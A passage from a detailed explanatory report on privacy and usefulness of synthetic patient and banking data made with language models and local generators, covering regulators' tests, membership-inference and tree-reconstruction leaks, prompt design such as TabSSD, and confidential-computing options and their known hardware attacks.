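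Between these cases, the answer depends on what someone could do with a probable match. The insurer described earlier, whose estimate rose to 63% after a hit, would have weak proof in court, but it might well treat the applicant differently by charging them more.

Under what the EDPB calls the contextual approach, the hospital considers only people who could realistically obtain the table, along with the information and skills available to them. A research partner with strong access controls and no medical reports on the patients may have no way to run the attack. If the hospital publishes the table, it must consider the insurer, the neighbour and everyone else. The EDPB also offers a simplified approach that ignores differences between recipients. This approach is more cautious and doesn't require the hospital to predict who might be interested.

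HIPAA raises a similar question through its two de-identification methods, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination. Safe Harbor is hard to apply to synthetic data because an admission date copied from a real patient looks the same as an invented one. Expert Determination fits better, and an expert could use membership attacks as part of the evidence. A hospital does not gain "actual knowledge" that its own table identifies someone merely by reading about such attacks, but it could by running one and recognising 12 patients.

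### The UK regulators' position

Under the ICO's guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, whether synthetic data counts as personal data depends on whether someone could infer information about the original people from it. The ICO does not treat synthetic data as a separate legal category. It recognises that some generators are vulnerable to membership inference, and suggests removing outliers or using differential privacy to protect the people most at risk.

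The ICO also uses a "motivated intruder" test to judge whether someone is identifiable. The hospital imagines a reasonably competent person who wants to identify a patient and can use public sources and ordinary investigative methods, but has no specialist skills such as hacking. This person could probably run LevAtt, which only compares strings of text, if they already had a patient's record. Most such intruders could not train 1,000 generators, as Yao and colleagues did. A table could therefore pass the test and still be vulnerable to attack by an expert, and the ICO expects more caution where the data would attract one.

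The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, has encouraged them to use synthetic data, such as by offering synthetic datasets for testing new products. This does not exempt them from data-protection law, so a bank still has to show that its own table is anonymous. British courts are not bound by *EDPS v SRB*, but they may take it into account.

### "Synthetic data are anonymous by construction"

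People who sell or use synthetic data sometimes argue that this testing is unnecessary. They say that every row is invented and has no counterpart in the real table, so no row relates to a real person or can identify one.

Each row of an ordinary de-identified table still describes one real patient, who can be identified by linking the row to a name. Synthesis breaks this link between rows and patients. If the generator has learned from a large population and no single person affects it much, the synthetic data contains mostly general knowledge, which the EDPB does not count as personal data.

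The claim that no row has a counterpart is weak because language models do not reliably meet that goal. In LLaMA's worst runs, LevAtt identified most of the members, though every row was nominally synthetic. A row can also reveal something about a patient without being a copy. The EDPB notes that information may relate to a person even if the link appears only after further processing, and it lists synthetic data among the outputs from which someone could draw a specific inference.

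The argument is stronger when the prompt contains no real rows. A table that a model writes from column names alone cannot leak the registry, because the model never received it. The rows may still describe real people, as most of the rows Gemini wrote for Nnona did.

A publisher could make the claim true by using a generator that mathematically limits each person's influence on the output. Without such a limit, "synthetic" describes only how the hospital made the table, and whether the table is anonymous remains a question of fact. The EDPB expects a controller to keep records of the process and its tests, and recommends repeating the assessment as attacks improve. If identifying people later becomes realistic, the data count as personal again. The hospital cannot then recall copies that strangers have downloaded, though it can withdraw a table from a partner under contract.

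## What hospitals and banks gain and lose with replacement data

Whether a synthetic table is anonymous matters most when its owner shares it with others. Hospitals and banks also make synthetic rows for in-house work, some of which needs no real rows. The FCA's *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services* (2024), written by an expert group that the British regulator convened, divides the uses of synthetic data into three categories. It reports the members' experience, not the regulator's policy.

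| Use | Does it need real rows? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a table with outsiders | Only if the recipient will draw conclusions from the data; column names and codes are enough for writing analysis software | A research partner, a supplier or the public |
| Enlarging a small or unbalanced table | Usually, because the new rows must resemble the scarce ones | Staff who already have the real table |
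| Testing software | Rarely | Developers, who often work for another company |

If a task uses no real rows, it exposes none to the API provider. Results carry little risk of leaking private information when only the registry's own analysts see them.

### Testing software

The expert group's best example of working without real rows concerns authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. In 2022 the FCA and the payments regulator held an event for companies developing ways to stop it. The pseudonymised records available from real banks had no transaction descriptions, no links between banks, and no labels showing which payments were frauds.

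A contractor therefore built a simulation in which invented people earned wages, shopped, paid bills and texted one another over two simulated years, while invented fraudsters tried known scams on them. The contractor based the typical amounts and the mix of scams on published fraud statistics. The simulation used no real customer data, so the organisers could release the result widely. Building it took considerable expert work. Its designers also made scams more common than they really are, so anyone who trains a fraud detector on it needs to test the detector on real payments before relying on it.

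To check a data-entry form, a hospital can have a language model write rows from just the column names, or use a short script to draw random values. Testers can write the extreme cases they want themselves, such as a patient aged 104 or a missing admission date.

Testing a predictive model is harder. In another of the group's trials, members trained a program to sort bank transactions into categories, replacing some or all of the real training data with synthetic data. A text generator wrote the replacement transaction descriptions one token at a time. Accuracy fell by 2.5% from the all-real benchmark when half the training data was synthetic, by 5% when 70% was synthetic, and by 32% when all of it was. These figures don't measure the benefit of adding synthetic data to the real data, because the synthetic data replaced real data.

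The same project generated synthetic customer profiles, and the FCA's expert group reports that "over 90%" of the rows were not copies of real ones. In a table of 10,000 profiles, nearly 1,000 could therefore be copies of real customers' data, not counting near-copies. The group published a second report in August 2025, but it does not offer guidance, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA report using synthetic data in financial services* (2025), so banks are unlikely to learn from it how many copies are acceptable.

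### Enlarging a table that stays in-house

Fraud typically makes up less than 0.2% of card and other payments, according to the expert group. A bank with 100,000 transactions would have fewer than 200 examples of fraud to train a detector on. The group found that adding synthetic examples worked well as long as the real ones stayed in the training data. It considers the privacy of the synthetic rows a minor concern because the bank is combining them with the originals.

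That reasoning covers only exposure through the synthetic output. If the bank uses a hosted model to generate the new fraud records, it sends its customers' stolen-card transactions to the provider, so it should first check whether a local method would be good enough.

SMOTE is the obvious candidate for generating scarce cases. *Fraud is Not Just Rarity* (2025) used it to add 50, 75 and 100 synthetic frauds to a table of card transactions, and describes it as a strong baseline whose new points can lie too close to the real ones. That closeness is dangerous if the bank publishes the table, but does little harm if the new points are only added to the real data for training. *Large Language Models for Imbalanced Classification* (2025) argues that existing language-model methods produce too little variety when they generate scarce cases, though the paper is promoting a replacement for them. The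 argument for a hosted model is still strongest when the table is very small, as with the 20 Covid patients in the experiment by Seedat and colleagues.

Lenders also enlarge their data without generating whole rows. They know whether accepted applicants repaid their loans but not whether rejected applicants would have, so they attach an estimated outcome to each rejected application. The other columns stay real, so the file is as sensitive as before. The expert group warns that "one cannot create information from nothing" and recommends using rejected applicants' records with other lenders where possible. The warning applies to the registry too, because a thousand synthetic patients made from 64 real ones may help a classifier but are not evidence about a thousand patients.

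### Surgical records from a description

Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, tested what a hosted model can generate from prompts that contain no patient rows. They used GPT-4o's chat interface to request a table of 6,166 surgical patients with 13 columns. The first prompt only described the columns. The second added averages, standard deviations and ranges for numerical columns, and percentages for categories. They compared both results with a public table from a hospital in Seoul.

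Given only the description, GPT-4o produced a tidy file in which every body mass index agreed with the patient's height and weight. But only two of the 13 columns, the running case number and sex, statistically matched the real ones.

| | Real patients | Description only | With statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 61.8 kg | 97.4 kg | 61.7 kg |
| Average operation | 2.3 hours | 6.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
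| Had diabetes | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Received a transfusion | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Average BMI | 23.3 | 32.6 | 23.6 |

GPT-4o split most categories evenly. It put 19% of patients in the fifth of six grades of ill health, which is for people unlikely to survive without the operation, while the real table had no patients in that grade.

When the prompt included the statistics, 12 of the 13 columns matched. The exception was BMI, which GPT-4o had to calculate. The comparison mostly checks whether GPT-4o reproduced the figures it was given, which a few lines of code that draw random numbers could also do.

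Barr and colleagues did not test whether the synthetic data preserved relations between columns, but the BMI error suggests that it lost at least one, the tendency of taller people to weigh more. Drawing height and weight independently, using the averages and spreads in the synthetic table, would give an average BMI of about 23.6, the same as GPT-4o's figure.

They assumed privacy without testing it. The assumption is reasonable for the first prompt, which contained nothing about individual patients, but the second prompt gave ranges, which reveal the exact values of the patients with the lowest and highest measurements.

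### Three newer models and the relations they missed

Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation*, checked the relations between columns directly. They took 1,000 Japanese hospital records of patients with hip fractures and sent summary statistics for 12 columns to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model generated one set of 1,000 synthetic patients in September 2026. The prompt asked for clinically plausible relations but gave no correlations.

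The percentages in each category were within 1.5 points of the real ones for all three models. Gemini matched the averages almost exactly, and Claude came close. GPT-5.6 Sol was further off. Its synthetic patients had an average score of 4.9 out of 100 for daily functioning at admission, compared with 15.9 for the real patients.

The correlations, which run from −1 to 1, were much less reliable:

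| Columns compared | Real | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Wait for rehabilitation and wait for surgery | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Functioning at admission and at discharge | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

In real hospitals, patients who stay longer receive more rehabilitation, but length of stay and amount of rehabilitation were almost unrelated in Claude's table. The table also included 24 patients who had received more rehabilitation than even a generous reading of Japanese billing rules would allow in the time available.

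Momosaki and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict functioning at discharge. Trained and tested on real patients, it explained 26% of the variation. Trained on synthetic patients and tested on real ones, it explained 17% with GPT's table and 15% with Gemini's. With Claude's, it did worse than predicting the average for everyone. Yet the same kind of model explained 63% of the variation among Claude's synthetic patients, so a researcher with only that table would have had good reason to trust the result.

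Momosaki and colleagues state that they did not test privacy. They recommend such synthetic tables for teaching and for preparing analysis code, but not for estimating treatment effects or predicting how patients will do. Although they sent only statistics to the three services, the company that owned the records still had to approve the transfer, and its approval did not let them distribute the synthetic tables.

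### When the model receives patient data

In *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, Lin, Yu and Lee (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 model an example file from a database of American intensive-care stays. They asked it for 1,000 synthetic patient records, then trained classifiers on those records to predict which real patients died.

The classifiers' AUC was 0.82 with five columns and 0.81 with ten, but it fell to 0.69 with 15 and 0.53, close to guessing, with 20. Generating 10,000 patients with ten columns raised the AUC to 0.92. With all 83 columns, no style of prompt did better than 0.62.

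In the 83-column table, sex, length of stay and some other columns closely matched the real data. Bilirubin, creatinine and a measure of blood clotting matched it least well. A few very ill intensive care patients have far higher values on these tests than everyone else, which may be why the model got them wrong.

Lin and colleagues ran a membership attack. Its AUC was 0.45 with five columns and 0.44 with ten, no better than guessing, and rose as they added more columns. They interpret the results for wide tables as a complete loss of privacy. But they report that those tables were less realistic, and copying patient records should make a table more realistic. The attack may instead have been separating real rows from synthetic ones, which would not reveal who was in the example file.

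### Comparisons with a local generator

None of these three studies compared the hosted model with a simple generator run on the hospital's own computers. Momosaki and colleagues explain that CTGAN needs patient rows, while their language models received only statistics. This difference would make the comparison unequal, but a hospital already has the rows and is choosing between using them locally and sending information to a hosted model.

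Two other studies did compare language models with local generators. In *Zero-shot generation of synthetic neurosurgical data with large language models* (2025), GPT-4o beat CTGAN on overall similarity when each generated 139 patient records, but CTGAN did better when each generated 1,390. *Knowledge-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Zero-Shot Psychiatric Data* (2026) gave a language model clinical manuals and no patient rows, then compared its tables for six anxiety disorders with those of CTGAN and TVAE, which had trained on real patient data. The language model reproduced relations between pairs of columns best for two disorders. The local generators usually did better otherwise, as one would expect given their training data.

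Privacy testing is weaker still. *SynLLM* (2025) ran 20 open language models on medical tables and based its privacy score on measures such as how close synthetic rows lie to real ones, the kind of check that missed the copied digits described earlier. A model can also score well on such measures by generating unrealistic rows. GPT-2-Large, an old and fairly weak model, got the best privacy score on a diabetes table while losing fidelity to the real data.

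A hospital cannot replace these tests with a pass mark. *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care*, which involved work with data-protection officers and lawyers, concluded that no fixed score could settle whether a table complies with privacy law. It also found no generator that was best at fidelity, usefulness and privacy together.

### Borrowers in financial distress

For finance, the most detailed recent figures come from generators that run locally. In *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested four generators on six public tables of census, bank and credit data, and built differentially private versions of CTGAN and TVAE. The largest table covers 150,000 borrowers, of whom 6.68% got into serious financial difficulty within two years.

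The scores below come from classifiers trained on each table and tested on real borrowers. Each score averages the share of distressed borrowers correctly identified and the share of other borrowers correctly identified, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training data | Distressed borrowers | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Real table | 6.68% | 0.594 |
| Gaussian copula | 6.68% | 0.502 |
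| TabDiff | 6.32% | 0.583 |
| CTGAN | 33.0% | 0.628 |
| TVAE | 1.86% | 0.666 |
| TVAE with differential privacy (epsilon 5) | 0.02% | 0.500 |

The Gaussian copula is a classical method that reproduces each column and the correlations between columns, but not more complicated patterns. It produced exactly the right number of distressed borrowers, but a classifier trained on its rows learned almost nothing about recognising them. TVAE produced far too few distressed borrowers, yet training on its rows gave the best score, even better than training on the real table. Zuo and colleagues cannot fully explain this result. Counting the rare cases is therefore a poor test of whether a table represents them well.

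A synthetic table can contain too few distressed borrowers to be useful. At a rate of 0.02%, a table as large as the original would have about 30, compared with 10,000 in the real data. Privacy noise accounts for only part of the shortage, because the modified TVAE produced just 2.75% distressed borrowers without any noise.

Zuo and colleagues also tried removing most of the ordinary borrowers before training the generator, so that half of those left were distressed. On this table, the classifier's score rose by 15% for TVAE and 34% for TabDiff. But half of the borrowers in the synthetic table are also distressed, which would mislead anyone who used it to estimate how common distress is.

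Zuo and colleagues' privacy results are hard to interpret. They planted one mislabelled record and tested whether an attacker could tell which synthetic tables came from a generator trained on it. The attacker was right close to 50% of the time in nearly every test, even against generators with no protection. Most often, the attack program had given the same answer for every table. Zuo and colleagues rightly refuse to treat this as proof of safety. They also found that distance scores depended more on the dataset than on the generator.

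They did not test any language models. The closest evidence for prompted models is the card-transaction experiment by Pelusi and colleagues, in which none of the synthetic samples contained a fraudulent transaction.

### Protecting the rare case or representing it

The registry has one six-year-old. Researchers studying the disease in children want that patient in the synthetic table, and a parent at the child's school could learn the diagnosis from it. Suppose this parent puts the chance that the child is in the registry at 10%, then sees a six-year-old in the published table. As with a hit in a membership attack, this multiplies the odds by the ratio of two rates: how often the generator's tables show such a child if the real one is in the registry, and how often if not. Here are three generators, with invented figures:

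| Generator | Tables showing a child, if the six-year-old is in the registry | Tables showing a child, if not | Parent's estimate after seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the real data closely | 90 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 83% |
| Suppresses rare rows | 20 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 53% |
| Often invents children anyway | 90 in 100 | 60 in 100 | 14% |

Suppression protects the child mostly by leaving children out. When one does appear, the parent still learns a lot. The prompt changes that Byun and colleagues tested worked much the same way.

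Inventing children regardless of the data protects the patient better and keeps children in the table. But the information about the disease in those rows then comes largely from the model's general knowledge, which can be far from the truth about real patients, as the hip-fracture tables show. In the surgical table, for example, twelve of the real patients were graded six for ill health, the grade for brain-dead organ donors. Given the percentages, GPT-4o produced ten. If it drew the columns independently, as the BMI figures suggest, most of those ten would be listed for an operation other than a transplant.

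A table without outliers is still useful for some jobs. Software testers lose nothing, since they can write their own outliers. A research partner studying how blood test results vary with age among adults may lose little. But people studying childhood disease or fraud lose the records they need, and they may not notice. If a table includes no children, for example, they could conclude that children don't get the disease. The hospital should therefore tell recipients which groups are missing or invented.

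For questions about rare patients, the partner can write and debug its analysis on a synthetic table, and the hospital can then run the finished program on the real registry and return the results. Momosaki and colleagues similarly suggest using synthetic data for preparation and real data for conclusions. The hospital still has to check that a result about one or two patients doesn't identify them. A bank that wants a fraud detector can often avoid the conflict by keeping the real and synthetic fraud cases in-house.

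### A leaked diagnosis and a leaked payment history

How much protection rare cases need also depends on the harm a leak would cause. A bank can replace a stolen card and refund the money, but a hospital can't make a leaked diagnosis private again. If the disease is inherited, the leak also affects relatives who never attended the hospital. Being in a disease registry reveals the disease, whereas being in a bank's general table of transactions usually reveals only that someone is a customer. Membership matters much more in a table of people who defaulted on loans or fell for a scam, since lenders might turn away the defaulters and criminals might target the scam victims again.

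The expert group argues that a single transaction is hard to trace to a person. This is plausible for £142 spent on food, but less so for an unusual payment that someone else knows about. A full payment history can reveal far more, including where a person shops, worships and travels, and payments to a specialist clinic can reveal a diagnosis. It also gives an attacker many more values to match. A leaked history could therefore do as much harm as a leaked diagnosis, or more, although the GDPR protects health data more strictly.

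A bank could reduce the risk by splitting histories into single, unlinked transactions before making or sharing synthetic data. This would suit a program that sorts payments into categories, but not one that detects money laundering, because each payment may look ordinary when only the sequence is suspicious.

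## Keeping the rows at home

A hospital can use a language model to make synthetic patient records without showing the provider any real patient's row. It can send a description of the table instead, or run the model where the provider cannot read the prompt. Using a description usually makes the synthetic data less accurate, as it did for the hip-fracture tables, and a detailed description can reveal individual patients' values.

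### Four kinds of description

The table runs from the least revealing description to the most.

| What the prompt contains | For the registry | What the provider could learn about a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Column names | Age, postcode district, admission date, laboratory value, outcome | Nothing, if the names contain no values |
| Ranges and categories | Ages 6 to 83, and a list of districts | The youngest patient's exact age, and that someone in TR19 has the disease |
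| Summary statistics | Averages, spreads, counts and correlations | One patient's value, by comparing two versions of an average |
| Dependence rules | Patients over 70 with a laboratory value above 483.4 died | The outcome of the only patient who fits |

Even column names need checking, because some programs turn each category into its own yes-or-no column, and a column named `district_TR19` reveals where a patient lives. Ranges are easy to make safe because they don't have to come from the data. The hospital can give the age range as 0 to 100 and list every district in the country as an allowed value, as in a JSON schema.

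Averages look harmless but can leak when the hospital sends them twice. Suppose it ran the job in October 2025 with 63 patients and an average laboratory value of 298.7. It ran the job again after the 71-year-old from TR19 joined, when the average was 301.7. Anyone with both prompts can calculate

$$64 \times 301.7 - 63 \times 298.7 = 490.7,$$

which is within three units of the patient's real value, 487.9. Rounding the averages to one decimal place limits the error to about six units either way. A provider that keeps logs for 30 days could hold both prompts at once.

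*SynLLM* made a similar comparison of four prompts. One included up to five real rows, and the others contained column descriptions, summary statistics, or rules from medical guidelines, such as that a pregnant patient must be female. Guideline rules reveal nothing about the patients, unlike rules fitted to their data. For the summary statistics, the researchers merged categories with fewer than five people into "Other", which would hide TR19, but they kept exact minimums and maximums, which are real patients' values.

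They conclude that guideline rules gave the best balance of privacy and quality, but their scores are weak evidence for this. On a table of cirrhosis patients, most models scored worse for privacy with guideline rules than with real rows in the prompt, even though a model cannot copy rows from a prompt that has none. Like other distance scores, their privacy score can fall when synthetic rows become more realistic. They also meant to combine quality and privacy with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low, but the printed figures are ordinary averages. One model scored 1.00 for quality and 0.26 for privacy, and its combined score is printed as 0.63, but the harmonic mean is 0.41.

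### TabSSD, step by step

In August 2026, Li and colleagues published TabSSD, a method that sends dependence rules to a language model and gets back a program instead of rows. For the registry, it would work like this:

1. On its own computers, the hospital fits a decision tree for each column. A decision tree predicts a value through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether age is above 70.5. Another tree predicts the outcome from all the other columns.
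2. Software shortens most of the trees. It keeps the column's type and range, which other columns the tree used, and how well the tree predicted. It keeps the outcome tree whole, including the number of patients in each final group, or leaf, and the share with each outcome.
3. The software renames the columns `feature_0`, `feature_1` and so on, and replaces categories with whole numbers.
4. The summary goes into a prompt with the task, the quality and privacy measures, and a worked example. Li and colleagues sent each prompt to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times.
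5. Each reply contains a Python program, which the hospital runs on the real table. It discards programs that crash, take more than 100 seconds or exceed a limit on a re-identification score.
6. It keeps the program whose rows match the real table best.

For the Adult census table, Gemini's program divided people into four groups by family relationship and education. Within each group, it picked real people at random and copied each person's relationship, education level and age together. It then filled in the other columns one by one, using small decision trees and some random variation.

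Li and colleagues tested TabSSD on 12 tables against nine other generators. Marginal error measures how far single synthetic columns differ from the real ones, and pairwise error does the same for relations between two columns.

| Generator | Marginal error | Pairwise error |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 3.48% | 3.16% |
| TabDiff | 3.74% | 6.94% |
| TabSSD | 3.80% | 3.89% |
| ARF | 5.09% | 4.85% |
| CTGAN | 15.28% | 14.22% |

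TabSSD had the best average rank of the ten methods (2.17) across six measures of fidelity, usefulness and privacy. Its average error on pairs of columns was lower than TabDiff's only because of one table, Blood, where TabDiff's error was 40.86%. On the other 11 tables, TabDiff's average error was slightly lower, at 3.85% compared with 4.00% for TabSSD.

ARF trains random forests, which are collections of decision trees, to tell real rows from synthetic ones, and draws new rows from the trees' leaves. It runs on an ordinary processor without contacting any outside service. On a table of heart patients, 189 of whom were used for training, ARF took 6.5 seconds, compared with 106 for TabSSD, and came close to TabSSD on both errors. TabSSD did better on average, but a hospital with a small table could reasonably try ARF before sending anything out.

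The clinical case used 470 patients who had chest surgery, 70 of whom died within a year. Each generator learned from 270 patients, including 41 who died, and added 458 synthetic patients of each outcome to the training data. Classifiers trained with TabSSD's rows identified 59% of the deaths among the other 200 patients, compared with 33% for ARF, the next-best generator. But TabSSD's balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for deaths and survivors, was only 0.578, which implies that the classifiers wrongly flagged about 43% of the survivors. SMOTE's balanced accuracy was 0.564.

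The registry, with 64 patients, would be a harder test than any of these, since the smallest training table had 121 rows. Hiding the column names also removes much of the reason for using a language model on so few patients, because Gemini cannot apply what it learned about blood tests in training to a column labelled only `feature_3`. The new names also conceal little, since a whole-number column that runs from 6 to 83 is obviously an age.

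### "No row leaves, so nothing leaks"

TabSSD sends no complete row, but the summary it sends can still leak private information because some of its numbers describe only one or two patients. Li and colleagues don't claim that nothing leaks.

Li and colleagues printed the whole prompt for Adult, which is based on 32,561 people. It gives the exact lowest and highest value of every numerical column. One leaf contains 533 people, with a share of 0.004 in the lower income group, so just two people in that leaf had low incomes. The registry is about 500 times smaller, and its tree might look like this invented one:

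```
lab_value <= 483.4              50 patients, died 0.080
lab_value > 483.4
    age <= 70.5                 13 patients, died 0.538
    age > 70.5                   1 patient,  died 1.000
```

The last line describes the 71-year-old. A reader who knows that this person is in the registry, and that no other patient over 70 had such a high result, learns that the patient died. The threshold, 483.4, can also reveal the patient's exact laboratory value, because common software places a split halfway between two neighbouring values, here 478.9 and 487.9. An insurer with the medical report of the patient whose value was 478.9 could double 483.4 and subtract 478.9 to get 487.9.

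A set of complete trees can reveal far more than one tree. In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) rebuilt all or nearly all of the training rows behind some random forests, using only information that common software stores with the model. Each tree's splits and leaf counts rule out some possible tables, and a solver searches for a table consistent with all of them (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026). Adding random noise to the counts does not always prevent this. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) reports that, in its tests, every noise-protected forest that still predicted usefully was vulnerable.

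TabSSD sends one complete tree and short summaries of the others, so an attacker would have much less information. Rebuilding the whole registry from one prompt seems unlikely, though Li and colleagues did not test this. They also offer no formal guarantee, leaving formal privacy mechanisms to future work.

The hospital can remove the worst of the leakage before it sends the prompt by requiring at least ten patients in every leaf, rounding the thresholds and using ranges from general knowledge. It might also leave out the leaf counts. Li and colleagues tried replacing the complete outcome tree with a short summary. The results were slightly better on the heart table but much worse on a table of credit-card defaults, where the marginal error rose from 1.00% to 11.78%.

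Programs also fail, and an analyst will want to paste the error message back into the chat. Python's error messages often include the value that caused the problem, such as "TR19". Li and colleagues suggest feeding the results of failed runs back to the model as a future improvement, which would require filtering out such values.

### What the program can copy

The program runs on the real table, so its output can contain real patients' data even if the prompt contained none. One program that Gemini wrote for a table of cars stored the real rows and returned one of them unchanged 98% of the time. Li and colleagues present this as a failure that a reader can find in the code, which is an advantage over a neural network.

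The automatic checks seem less likely to catch copied rows. The re-identification score comes from clustering the real and synthetic rows together and finding the cluster with the most real rows per synthetic row. A table that repeated every real row once would score 1, about the best possible. The last selection step picks the program whose output is closest to the real table, which favours copying. The final results include distance to real records, and the program chosen for the car data showed little sign of copying, but the published selection steps do not use that measure.

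Partial copying is harder to notice. If Gemini treated the registry as it treated the Adult dataset, its program might copy age, postcode district and admission date together from real patients and generate only the laboratory value and outcome. Every synthetic row would then carry one patient's real quasi-identifiers. Someone at the hospital should therefore read the program before running it. Because it is outside code with access to the whole registry, they should also run it on a computer without network access.

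### Where else the model can run

If a description isn't accurate enough, the hospital can put real rows in the prompt and change who operates the model.

| Where the model runs | Who could still read the rows | Main cost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own computers | Hospital staff, or an intruder | Hardware, and people to maintain it |
| A cloud account the hospital controls | The cloud company, if it chose to or a court ordered it to | Rent for graphics processors |
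| Protected hardware at a provider | Someone who defeats the hardware, or the authors of faulty software on it | Some speed, and a limited choice of models |
| A provider that computes on encrypted text | Nobody without the hospital's key, if the encryption works | Very slow output from a small model |

Hospitals usually run an open-weight model when they use their own computers. The models in *SynLLM* had up to 34 billion parameters. LLaMA 3.3 has 70 billion and takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is too much for the 80 gigabytes of memory on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces the total to about 35 gigabytes but lowers quality somewhat.

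The hospital may not need a language model. In *Democratizing Tabular Data Access with an Open-Source Synthetic-Data SDK*, Krchova, Vargas Vieyra and colleagues (2025) describe free software from their company, MOSTLY AI, that trains a small generator on a CPU or GPU. It merges rare categories, trims extreme values and stops training early to limit memorisation. Differential privacy is available but off by default. The software also has a "client mode" that uses the company's cloud service, so an analyst who picks the wrong mode could send the registry outside the hospital.

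Renting a machine keeps the rows from the model's developer but not necessarily from the cloud company. Encryption protects the rows on disk and on the network, but an ordinary machine has to decrypt them to run the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who could then read the prompt: the software that manages the machine, another customer with enough privileges, or someone with physical access.

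### Confidential computing

Confidential computing closes that gap with hardware. The processor encrypts the memory that the model uses and keeps the keys from the operator's own software. People call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The hospital's script would use one in three stages:

1. The hardware measures the software loaded in the enclave and signs a certificate of the result, a step known as attestation.
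2. The script compares the certificate with the published fingerprint of software that outsiders have inspected.
3. If they match, the script encrypts the patients' rows so that only the enclave can read them, and sends them.

If the script skips the comparison, the hospital gains little, because it is again relying on the provider's word. The certificate also shows only which software is running. That software could still log the rows, so someone has to read its source code, which the provider must make available.

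These services are new. Kerner (2026) reported in September, in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, that Cohere, a Canadian model developer, had added confidential computing to a product that gives each customer separate machines. Cohere plans to publish the software that runs on them so that auditors can check it. OpenAI announced on 25 November that it was piloting such a service with a small group of business customers, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). Most hospitals therefore cannot yet use OpenAI's models this way.

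Measurements of the lost speed disagree:

- Asad and Grunseid, whose company sells the technology, measured a loss of 1–3% on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell processors with careful configuration, and 30–40% with standard software.
- Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found 4–8% on H100s.
- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, a study from Mozilla, report drops of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models. They divided by the slower speed, and on the usual calculation their figures give 15.0% and 17.5%.

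Configuration explains much of the spread. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction sent to the graphics processor took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, while the calculations hardly slowed down. In their synthetic test, sending 181 instructions separately made each step take 2.41 times as long, and bundling them reduced this to 1.04 times. The difference matters to a company with millions of users, but a hospital that wants 1,000 synthetic patients once would lose about 40 minutes on a one-hour job at the worst of these rates.

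Security is the bigger concern. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. The attacker places a cheap device between a memory chip and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. SecurityWeek reported that the recordings can reveal the keys that sign certificates for Intel's and AMD's enclaves, and that an attacker can use these keys to undermine NVIDIA's protection for graphics processors too. The hospital's script could then accept a valid-looking certificate from an unprotected machine.

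The attack requires physical access and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of the operating system's core. Whoever runs the data centre has both, unlike a thief on the internet. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Chip makers accepted this weakness for speed, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, so customers have to judge the building and its operator separately from the certificate. An enclave in a large cloud company's data centre protects well against a model developer who has no access to the machines, but it protects less well when one company owns both the model and the building.

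*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors without physical access.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a researcher who planted fake secrets in prompts to many providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which relays prompts, then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. A provider's use of enclaves is not enough reason to trust it with the registry, although this incident doesn't show that anyone broke an enclave.

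Computing on encrypted text would remove the need to trust the hardware. On 30 November 2026, the company Belfort released Bel-0, which runs a Llama model with eight billion parameters. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) describes it as the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. The customer encrypts the prompt and holds the only key to the reply. Bel-0 writes two tokens a second, so at 20 tokens per row, 1,000 synthetic patients would take nearly three hours, which a hospital could tolerate. The model's small size is a more serious limit than its speed, and Belfort calls the release a research preview.

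### The recipient's view

Running the same model locally doesn't change what a recipient can learn from the synthetic table. If the hospital ran LLaMA on its own computers instead of through Groq, Groq would learn nothing, but an insurer with the synthetic table could still run every attack that Byun and colleagues tried, as well as the text-comparing attack from *When Tables Leak*. A hospital that switched from GPT-4o-mini to a local LLaMA might even leak more through the synthetic table, since LLaMA leaked more in both studies.

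Running the model locally makes exposure through the output easier to measure and reduce. The hospital can use the Tendency-based Logit Processor, which closed APIs do not allow. It can also generate the 6,500 tables needed to compare results with and without each patient. This takes processing time but sends no rows outside the hospital.

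## Differential privacy when only an API is available

Merging small groups and rounding thresholds removes only the leaks the hospital has anticipated. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from an algorithm's output, no matter what attack they use or what they already know. The algorithm must be randomized, usually by adding noise, and the hospital chooses how strict the limit is.

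### What an epsilon of 1 allows

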